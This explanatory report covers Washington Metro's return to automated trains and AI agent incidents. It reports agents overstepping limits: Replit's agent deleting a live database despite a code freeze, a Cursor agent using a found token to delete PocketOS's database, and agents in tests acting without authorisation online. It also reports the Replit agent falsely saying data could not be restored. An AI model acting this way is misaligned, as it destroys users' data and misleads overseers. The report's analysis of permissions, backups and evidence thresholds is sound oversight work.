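WMATA spent years upgrading the Red Line's signals. In April 2015 it returned the line's eight-car trains to automatic mode, according to Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015), and it planned to convert the other lines in 2017. But by the tenth anniversary of the crash, drivers were again running all the trains and WMATA was in no hurry to change that, Tuss reports in *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash*.

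Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) explains that WMATA left automatic driving off while it dealt with other safety issues. One was probably the 2021 derailment of a 7000-series train, Metro's newest model, after which WMSC ordered the whole series out of passenger service. Randy Clarke, WMATA's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the 2009 crash had "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years.

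The condition of the signals justified driving Red Line trains manually until about 2015, but the crash was a poor reason to continue for another nine years.

### Consent for the Red Line

WMATA first had to complete a safety certification, which meant identifying the hazards of automatic driving and showing how it would reduce them. By consenting, WMSC confirms that WMATA has followed this process properly (WMSC, 2026). The commission consented for the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and automatic service began six days later. The consent also allowed higher speeds, which now reach 75 mph in places, up from 59.

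Automatic mode stays off in bad weather, when people are working on the track, and when trains in both directions share one track, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025).

Trains began overrunning platforms at once. In an overrun, a train stops beyond the marker at the end of the platform and cannot serve the station normally. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives these counts:

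| Period | Automatic trains, Red Line | Manual trains, all lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

The Red Line had about 220 overruns by April, compared with 144 on the whole system in 2023, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*.

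Automatic trains overran stations about twelve times as often as drivers did. WMATA stressed that automatic trains had stopped correctly 99.97% of the time in 674,249 attempts, but they overran about once in 3,200 stops. Metro trains make about 1.15 million station stops a month, so drivers made roughly 3.5 million in the same period and overran 90 times, or once in 39,000 stops.

WMATA's main safety argument was about red signals, since a train that passes one may hit another train. In those first months, automatic trains passed no red signals, while manual trains on the other lines passed three. This was weak evidence, because automatic trains had made only about a sixth of all station stops. At the manual trains' rate, they would have passed about 0.6 red signals, so zero was the most likely result even if automatic driving was no safer.

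### Refusal and repairs

WMATA planned to extend automatic driving to the Green Line on 13 April 2025, but WMSC refused. WMSC had counted 217 overruns on the Red Line in automatic mode and 21 in manual, according to its *Minutes* (2025) for April. The commission wanted WMATA to understand the causes before adding any other line.

Operators caused some of the problems by misusing two buttons, one that stops the train and one that cancels the next station stop, as WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) describes. WMATA retrained the operators and set out to disable the cancel button. A software update did not disable it satisfactorily on the older cars, so technicians began doing so physically.

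Equipment faults also caused overruns. At Judiciary Square, where 46 of the overruns happened, WMATA found that 7000-series cars were detecting coils that were not there. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for September describe a related fault at some stations. Misaligned ends of the electrified third rail can spark and give off stray radio signals that interfere with a train's reading of the coils, so the train may miss its stopping point. WMATA realigned the rail ends, moved misplaced coils and slowed trains at the worst stations.

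Before it would consent to automatic driving on the Green and Yellow lines, WMSC asked for:

- a standing committee to review every overrun;
- a schedule for disabling the cancel button;
- a schedule for finishing an antenna update on the 7000-series cars;
- checks that operators, controllers and track workers were following the rules.

None of these conditions set a maximum number of overruns. According to WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for June, WMATA had a goal of 99% accuracy, but WMSC said this was not a safety threshold. Metro could have 11,500 overruns a month and still meet that goal.

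WMSC consented on 20 May after finding that WMATA had "substantially complied" with the certification requirements. The two lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of automatic service, compared with 40 on the Red Line. The improvement per stop was probably larger, because the two lines together made more automatic stops a day. But they still did worse than the Red Line had by April, when it was down to about one overrun a day after a few months of automatic service.

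On 10 June, members of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) said they needed more studies before automatic driving could return across the system, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow*. Two days later, WMSC consented to automatic driving on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, where it started on 15 June. By then, the Green and Yellow lines had been automatic for about three weeks.

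Overruns rose again. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for August list 192 across the six lines between 1 July and 1 August, more than in all of 2023. Just over half were on the Silver and Orange lines.

WMATA's tests could easily have missed the overrun problem. *Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025) reports that WMATA evaluated over 1,300 station stops before launching automatic operation on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines. If trains overrun once in 3,200 stops, a test of that length has about a two-in-three chance of showing no overruns.

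### Reliability or safety

Clarke told WMATA's board in May 2025 that overruns were a matter of reliability and "not a safety issue". WMATA noted that federal rules do not require transit agencies to report overruns, and said it knew of no comparable agency that tracked them as safety events. It also argued that track workers' protection does not depend on how a train is driven, because the workers follow their own procedures to keep trains away.

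WMSC mainly feared that a train might run past a platform and hit someone working on the track. It also warned that passengers might be unable to leave through some doors in an emergency, and that police might be unable to board.

In January 1996, the operator of an automatic Red Line train died when it ran past the platform at Shady Grove in snow and hit a parked train. Metro now keeps automatic mode off in bad weather, which reduces that danger, but the accident makes it hard to treat overruns as only a reliability problem.

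The comparison with other agencies is also weaker than it looks. Trains at WMATA's two unnamed peer agencies stopped correctly 99.98% of the time, almost the same as Metro's. But most Metro trains fill the platform, while the peers' platforms are two cars longer than most of their trains, so those trains can stop a little late with every door still at the platform.

WMATA's point about track workers is stronger. Automatic mode should be off wherever people are working, so a worker would be in danger only if someone had also made a mistake. But such mistakes are plausible. In summer 2025 WMATA reviewed a sample of training records for the employees who supervise safety at track worksites. The records did not support the qualifications of 130 employees, 88% of those in the sample with only an initial qualification. These employees may still have been properly trained, and WMATA has since introduced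 a revised protection programme, but in 2025 it was relying on a safeguard it could not fully document.

The classification mattered because WMSC oversees safety, not punctuality. If overruns were only a reliability problem, the commission had little reason to hold up the Green Line. In its *Letter to WMATA and WMSC Boards Urging Dispute Resolution Process*, the Greater Washington Board of Trade complained of a "years-long delay" and asked for a formal way to settle such disagreements. A formal process would be useful, but the April refusal delayed the Green Line by less than six weeks, and most of the fifteen years had passed before WMATA asked for consent.

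### The position in 2026

All six lines still run automatically. From June 2025 to spring 2026, Metro averaged 216 overruns a month, 199 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for April. The commission called this "a sustained condition" rather than a short-term fluctuation. The great majority of the overruns involved 7000-series cars, which had done little automatic running before the launch, so WMSC and WMATA had to learn how the cars behaved while running them with passengers aboard, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for March.

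A full repair depends on the manufacturer, Hitachi, and will take time. In May, WMATA was expanding a trial of new software from 32 cars to 64, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for that month. Overruns fell between April and May but remained the most common event WMATA reported to the commission. In June, the commissioners said the software was helping but would probably not prevent every overrun (WMSC's *Minutes* (2026)).

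WMSC has not withdrawn its consent for any line. It has said it will keep watching overruns until they show a sustained decline, but it has not given a number. In its annual report, WMSC says WMATA should deal with overruns before seeking consent for systemwide automatic driving. This is confusing because WMATA already has that consent in practice, since WMSC has consented to automatic driving on each line.

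WMATA could run only the 7000-series trains manually. This would prevent most of the overruns, but it would also give drivers more chances to pass red signals.

In April 2026 WMATA's board backed a more ambitious plan, costing nearly $1 billion, that could let Red Line trains run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033. It includes platform barriers, which would make accurate stopping more important because the train's doors would have to line up with the openings.

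### What manual running cost

WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reports that the average trip time has fallen from 25 minutes to 23.5, and the operating cost per mile from $13.25 to $12.38. Some of these gains come from the higher speed limit, and WMATA also changed routes and opening hours in June 2025.

WMATA had expected automatic driving on all lines to save about $7 million a year. If it had converted the other lines by 2017, as planned, instead of finishing in 2025, it might have saved roughly $56 million, and passengers would have had faster trains sooner.

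The evidence that automatic operation reduces red-signal violations is also much stronger than it was in 2025. WMATA says no train in automatic mode has passed a red signal since the systemwide launch in June 2025. At the drivers' earlier rate, a year of Metro service would have about a dozen violations. But that rate is based on only three events, and drivers still operate trains in bad weather and on shared tracks, so the true benefit may be smaller.

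Automatic driving has also led to about 2,200 more overruns a year than drivers would have had at their earlier rate, or nearly 200 for each violation avoided. It is therefore safer unless more than one in 200 of those extra overruns is as dangerous as passing a red signal. That seems unlikely, because the separate protection system still keeps trains apart.

Automatic driving on passenger lines has not ended human signal errors. In May 2025 WMSC adopted reports on six red-signal violations from 2024, four of them in rail yards (WMSC's *Minutes* (2025)). Trains passed red signals in two yards in September 2025, after every line had become automatic.

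The long gap also made the return harder. The 7000-series cars entered service in 2015, so Metro had no evidence about them from its decades of automatic running before the crash. Operators had to learn, or relearn, when not to press the buttons. The driving technology dated from the 1960s, and WMSC's engineer Paul Smith called it "very much antiquated".

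## When have AI agents had their authority cut?

In the clearest cases so far, a company took away one specific power from an AI agent, such as the ability to change customers' live data, and kept the agent running. The record is only a handful of incidents, mostly described by companies whose interests were at stake. Washington's Metro could compare its overruns with millions of station stops, but nobody has similar figures for AI agents.

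| Case | What the company changed | Since reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Its agent can no longer change data in live databases | No |
| Amazon's cloud business, December 2025 | Access to live systems needs a second person's review | Not reported |
| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Senior approval for AI-assisted changes, according to a leaked note; Amazon denies adding such a rule | Unclear |
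| PocketOS, April 2026 | Its hosting company made deletions reversible for 48 hours | Not reported |
| Swedish television series, October 2026 | Nothing reported; the broadcaster denies that AI was involved | Does not apply |
| US banks, October 2026 | Outside agents may not log in and move money | Not reported |

### Replit's code freeze

Replit lets people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent, which could write code, run commands and change his app's database. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customer data, according to a company announcement quoted by PulseAugur, so an experiment could damage real records.

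Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was supposed to change nothing. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reports. It then told Lemkin that Replit's restore function would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

The agent's judgement was poor, but it could do this much damage only because the freeze was an instruction to the model, not a lock on the database. The data could be recovered, but the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on how to do it, according to SaaStr. A more trusting customer might have believed the agent and given up on recovering the data.

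Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reports. The company began giving apps separate databases for development and live use. It also improved its restore function and added a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

The main restriction was still in force in December 2026. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live data but cannot change it. It can still alter the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and that change reaches the live database when the user publishes. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval. Users can still lose data if they rename a table and do not confirm the new name when Replit asks, because publishing then drops the data.

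The agent soon gained authority in other respects. In September 2025, less than two months after the deletion, Replit's *Introducing Agent 3* (2025) announced a version that the company called ten times more autonomous. That is a marketing figure, but it makes sense to give an agent more autonomy while keeping it away from live data, because it can then work alone for longer at less risk.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

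PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder told his side in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together with press reports, they give this sequence:

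1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that some login details did not match.
2. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine. A token is a stored key that lets a program act for its owner.
3. It used the token to send Railway's API, the interface through which programs give commands, an order to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway's API carried out the order at once. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

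An AI agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Rental firms temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it had been told not to take destructive or irreversible steps without permission.

The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but admits that its setup process did not make the choice clear. PocketOS had thus given the agent the power to delete its live database, probably without anyone deciding to. A list of the agent's powers based on its instructions would have omitted this one.

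Railway restored everything from separate disaster backups that it keeps at another site, though the loss looked permanent at first. Crane said that three months of reservations were gone, and Railway's first messages suggested that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The deletion had also made the other backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

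Railway then made every deletion through its API reversible for 48 hours and delayed the deletion of backups too. The new rule applies equally to people, scripts and agents. It doesn't change which actions a token allows, so an agent with the same token could still order the deletion, but the owner would have two days to notice and undo it. That is plenty for a database whose loss stops the business. An archive that nobody opens at weekends could still disappear, because 48 hours from a Friday afternoon ends before Monday morning. Replit allows seven days to recover a deleted live database.

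Tom's Hardware noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement. The only announced remedy came from the company whose software had carried out the agent's command, and it would work equally well if another agent made the same mistake.

### Instructions, permissions and backups

At both Replit and PocketOS, either a model with better judgement or a narrower permission would have prevented the loss, and a quick, obvious way to restore the data would have made it much less serious. Which of these shortcomings to call "the cause" is partly a matter of taste, unlike the choice of remedy.

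An owner can check a permission by trying to delete a test database with the agent's own credentials and seeing whether the system refuses. Checking that a model will never ignore an instruction is much harder, because the model may obey in every test and still disobey in an unusual situation. Telling an agent to stop therefore removes little of its authority if its permissions stay the same. The freeze at Replit and the rule against destructive steps at PocketOS both depended on the model's compliance.

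Narrow permissions that stop an agent from changing live data also stop it from repairing that data in an emergency. A fixed set of tools rules out unlisted actions, but an agent can still use a listed one at the wrong time or on the wrong project. So Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the predefined tools in Railway's newer connection for agents make it impossible for one to "go rogue".

### Amazon's disputed outages

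Amazon accepts that AI tools had some part in two incidents at the company, but denies that AI caused either of them.

The first was in December 2025 in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their costs. AWS employees told the newspaper that engineers gave AI tools the same permissions as a human operator. Futurism reports that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

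Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said someone had misconfigured an access role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon still introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which in effect restored a human approval step.

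The two accounts are mostly compatible. The role allowed the deletion, and Kiro carried it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same. But that rules out Kiro as a cause only if a person would have been about as likely to respond to the problem by deleting the environment, and neither side offers evidence on this. Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people here because they work faster, take more steps and stick less closely to what someone asked for. Railway had its own reasons to stress the agent's part, since a customer's database had just been deleted through its API.

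The second dispute concerns Amazon's online shop, which was down for nearly six hours in March 2026. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed senior engineers' approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting the note was prepared for. A senior vice-president wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

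Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

If Amazon's description is accurate, the tool advised and a person acted, so this was not a failure of delegated authority. The remedy would be to correct or remove old pages, as with the refund agent's stale records. The leaked note is good evidence that senior staff were worried about AI-assisted changes, but weaker evidence of a new restriction, since it could have described an existing approval rule. The March rollback is therefore only reported, unlike the December review, which is confirmed.

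### A television series and the question of blame

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start the following month. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

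TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, saying that AI had played no part (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the series, but the launch has moved to 2027.

TV4 has a reason to avoid an embarrassing story, but it is a named organisation reporting the result of an inquiry, while the original sources are anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says nobody has reported what the agent was doing on the server. Without better evidence, the case should not count as an agent failure. It does show the value of backups, since a working one would have saved the edit no matter who or what deleted it.

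Sometimes even a full account would leave the blame unclear. In November 2026, outages hit several US banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly installed software patches. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. People approved the patches, but it is unclear what information the tools had given them about the danger or the likely side effects. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to record this as human error or an AI incident.

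### Banks act before a loss

Replit, Railway and AWS each added a restriction after a specific failure. But several large US banks restricted AI agents that customers bring themselves mainly because of what those agents might do.

Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Customers can still give certain data services read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI agent authorises.

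JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab also block outside agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The evidence of danger is thin. Unnamed sources told Axios that some agents had attempted actions their users had apparently not requested. But a person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no such case, and Schwab's chief executive said his firm does not often have to block agents.

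The banks do have a problem with passwords. Some customers give an agent their login details, which let it do almost anything the customer can do online. Those details resemble the all-purpose token at PocketOS. If the agent makes a bad payment, the bank cannot easily call it unauthorised, because the customer handed over the password.

Banks also have a commercial motive for restricting agents. US banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A customer with $10,000 earning nothing would gain $400 a year at 4%, and the bank would lose cheap funding. The security argument may still be right, but this motive is a reason to ask whether a narrower restriction would be enough. Robinhood, for example, confines customers' trading agents to a separate account with limited funds.

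The ban is a rollback only for customers whose agents were already logging in, since the banks are denying everyone else's agents an authority they never had. Bank of America's condition for lifting its limits is unusual because it concerns who pays for mistakes, so the bank could meet it without agents becoming more reliable.

AI developers have also paused training of new models, which does not by itself reduce what existing agents may do for customers. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Anthropic halted some training after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

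### What nobody has counted

Companies have logs of their own products, but no one has a reliable count of the tasks agents perform across the industry to compare with the number of failures. The cases above therefore cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people doing the same work, or whether they are getting safer. In Stack Overflow's poll, the share of respondents using agents at work nearly doubled in a year. If reported incidents had also doubled, the risk per user might not have changed.

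Surveys of companies do not solve this. Cawley (2026) reports that over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue and affected their business or customers. The article is tagged with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems. A vendor can benefit from a frightening result if it also sells the protection.

Even an accurate survey of this kind would reveal little about the failure rate per task. Suppose each firm's agents perform 250,000 tasks a year. Half the firms would have at least one failure if about one task in 360,000 went wrong. If the agents performed only 2,500 tasks at each firm, the same survey result would require about one failure in 3,600, a rate a hundred times higher.

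Public databases of AI incidents collect useful leads, but they can pass on errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) states as fact that AI-assisted code caused outages in both the shop and AWS, a cause that Amazon denies. The entry on PocketOS in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the correct date, 24 April, but one of the articles filed with it, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Mallett's article wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. These mistakes are small, but they suggest that some articles and database entries received little checking.

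The agents' own explanations are not much better evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it matches what led to the action. News reports emphasized the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked and the PocketOS agent's written "confession". The Replit agent had also given Lemkin a false answer about recovering his data. Command logs and access records are stronger evidence.

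These cases became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, journalists heard from Amazon staff or saw documents, and anonymous sources spoke to Aftonbladet. None came to light through an independent investigation like those that followed the 737 MAX crashes, so rollbacks that no one disclosed are missing from the record.

The known cases also skew toward failures that are easy to notice. At Replit, PocketOS and AWS, the agent deleted something, and people notice a missing database within minutes. An agent that entered slightly wrong prices or changed the wrong customer's address might continue for months, and any backup made in the meantime would contain the errors.

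## How long a clean record justifies more authority?

If an AI agent has handled n independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A shop that will accept one wrong refund in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error before it lets the agent issue refunds without review, or about 4,700 cases if one of them went wrong. More harmful mistakes require more cases. For failures that kill people, the number is often too large to reach by testing, so regulators have to use other evidence as well.

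### The calculation

Suppose the refund agent gets each case wrong with probability p, and the result of one case has no bearing on the next.

1. The agent gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. A higher failure rate makes a long clean record less likely. At some value of p its probability falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

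Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above this value, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. For large n, the value is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 12 clean cases, the formula gives 22%. An agent that got 22% of its refunds wrong would still have a 5% chance of 12 clean cases in a row, so the shop cannot yet rule out such an agent. The chance that the thirteenth refund will be wrong is a separate figure, which the shop would put at one in 14, or about 7%, if it had started out treating every failure rate as equally likely.

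For a limit of one failure in 1,000, the formula requires 2,995 clean cases. If one case goes wrong, the shop must use the probability of at most one failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This falls to 5% after about 4,740 cases, so one mistake raises the requirement by roughly 1,750 cases.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the same formula to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They propose 29 clean approvals for edits to documents, where an operator might tolerate 10% failures, and 149 for changes to business logic, where it might tolerate 2%. Some actions, such as destructive commands, would always need approval because they cannot be undone, however clean the agent's record. Both work for Pheo, whose software decides when agents must ask for approval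 and currently applies a single threshold to every kind of action.

Researchers also use the approximation to plan tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which describes a benchmark of agent reliability, calculates that each condition needs a few hundred runs to support a claim that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs.

### A higher refund limit

The tolerable failure rate depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the shop will accept an average loss of five cents per refund and, to be cautious, assumes that each mistake loses the full amount the agent is allowed to pay.

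| Refund limit | Tolerable failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| $5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |

The last row is optimistic, because few shops get 100 requests a day for refunds of that size, and small claims may not reveal how the agent handles large ones. But a shop with few large claims saves little by automating them. If a shop gets 100 claims a day and one in 100 is for more than $500, an employee has to approve only one a day.

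Even when the failure rate is limited, the number of failures grows with the number of actions. At one mistake in 1,000 refunds, an agent that pays 3,000 refunds a month will make about three mistakes in that time. In Taneja and Weber's example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions. If the shop can afford only a certain loss each quarter, it should calculate the maximum failure rate from that loss and the expected number of refunds.

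### Failures too rare to test for

The same arithmetic requires an impractical amount of testing when the tolerable failure rate is tiny. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher (as reported in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had covered less than half of it by September 2025.

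Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even longer. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for some deaths along the way.

Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that some software on which lives depend must have a failure rate so low that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could establish it. For example, if a flight-control computer is allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testing would have to cover 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

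AI agents have an advantage in testing because a developer can run 300,000 simulated refunds far faster than a shop can collect real ones. The results apply to real refunds only to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them, so testing a software agent is often limited less by the number of cases than by how realistic they are.

### Using evidence from before the test

The simple formula leaves out everything known about a system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by having an assessor state how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, called the prior, and then update it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

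The conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues requires only a partial statement. Suppose the shop has added a simple check that blocks any refund larger than the original payment, and has tested this check thoroughly. On that basis, it is 90% confident that the agent pays fewer than one wrong refund in 10,000. Many different priors fit this statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. If the test produces no failures, that prior has two parts:

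- a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, the worst rate that still meets the shop's goal;
- a 10% chance that it is only just above one in 1,000, where a bad agent is hardest to detect.

After n clean cases, the shop's confidence that the rate is within one in 1,000 is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 830 cases instead of nearly 3,000. Similarly, someone 90% confident beforehand that driverless cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles rather than RAND's 275 million. Someone only 10% confident would need 476 million.

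The method needs fewer cases than the simple formula only because of the prior. For the refund agent, it needs more cases than the formula if the shop's prior confidence is below about 56%. At 95%, it needs no test, so a manager in a hurry could approve the agent on confidence alone.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how similar systems, checked in similar ways, performed over long use, and giving weight to simple safety devices that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The second suggestion suits AI agents better, because the shop can verify a fixed payment check, whereas few agents have a long enough record to show how often their developers' confidence was justified. But the payment check would not catch a refund of the right size paid to the wrong person.

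The method is also strict after a failure. Under the least favourable prior, an agent that meets its goal is now nearly perfect. Such an agent would hardly ever fail so soon, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent doesn't meet its goal. If we assume that no agent can do better than one wrong refund in a million, a single failure raises the requirement from 830 cases to about 7,700, well above the 4,700 required by the simple formula.

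Additional clean cases from old conditions also add less and less confidence under new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised confidence in the new one only from 84% to 90%.

### The ladder for twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators also deal with very rare failures by measuring a less serious event that happens more often. The US rules for extended operations (ETOPS) limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from a suitable airport. Although they concern engines rather than automation, they are a long-running example of authority that increases in steps as measured reliability improves.

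If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. In 1953, US rules required these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured by flying time on one engine. The FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). It now allows more than 180 minutes on some routes.

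Each step has a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the limit an aircraft type must meet, and the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, gives the rates that prompt an airline to review its operations. All these rates are 12-month averages.

| Flying time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours to approve the type | Airline's rate above which it must review |
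|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A type that passes the first gate with a rate above 0.02 also needs a list of corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. In part of the North Pacific, the middle review rate applies up to 207 minutes.

An airline that exceeds its review rate must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days, but it does not automatically lose permission. However, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency can withdraw a type's approval if the rate across the world's fleet becomes unacceptable.

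The FAA usually also requires 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. At the three permitted shutdown rates, an aircraft type would have about 12, five, or two to three shutdowns in that time. The FAA therefore uses those hours to measure a failure rate and doesn't require a clean record.

The main aim is to prevent the loss of both engines, which is far too rare to measure this way. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of an aircraft's two engines stops about once in 25,000 flight hours. The chance that the other stops within the next three hours is about one in 17,000. Multiplying these gives one double failure in roughly 400 million hours flown at the maximum distance.

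This rough calculation works only if the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause both to fail. The rules therefore restrict doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. An airline that cannot avoid this must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work, and must then test the result.

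ETOPS also accepts evidence from before service, as the Bayesian method does. A manufacturer can get approval with only 15,000 engine-hours if it does much more design analysis and testing. Even with no shutdowns, 15,000 hours would show only that the shutdown rate was below about 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is ten times the limit for 180-minute approval, so the decision has to depend mostly on the design evidence. Another route requires no service experience.

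Airlines get permission in stages to fly farther from an airport. To fly more than 240 minutes away, an airline needs at least 24 consecutive months of operating with permission for 180 minutes or more, including 12 with permission for 240, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121*.

Between 1985 and 2004, ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day, while engine shutdown rates fell by more than half. Engines might have improved without the rules, but the rules let the FAA allow limited flights while it learned how the engines performed, rather than ban the flights or allow them without limits.

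A shop could copy the approach by counting small errors, such as refunds that are wrong by a few dollars, instead of waiting for a large loss. This assumes that small errors predict large ones. Engineers know how one engine's failure can lead to a crash, but the link between an agent's small and large mistakes is much less clear.

### When the count misleads

A clean record of 3,000 refunds is weaker evidence if most of them concern the same faulty kettle. If the refunds fall into 100 groups and the agent treats every case in a group alike, the shop has evidence from only about 100 independent cases. That can rule out a failure rate above 3%, whereas 3,000 independent cases could rule out one above 0.1%.

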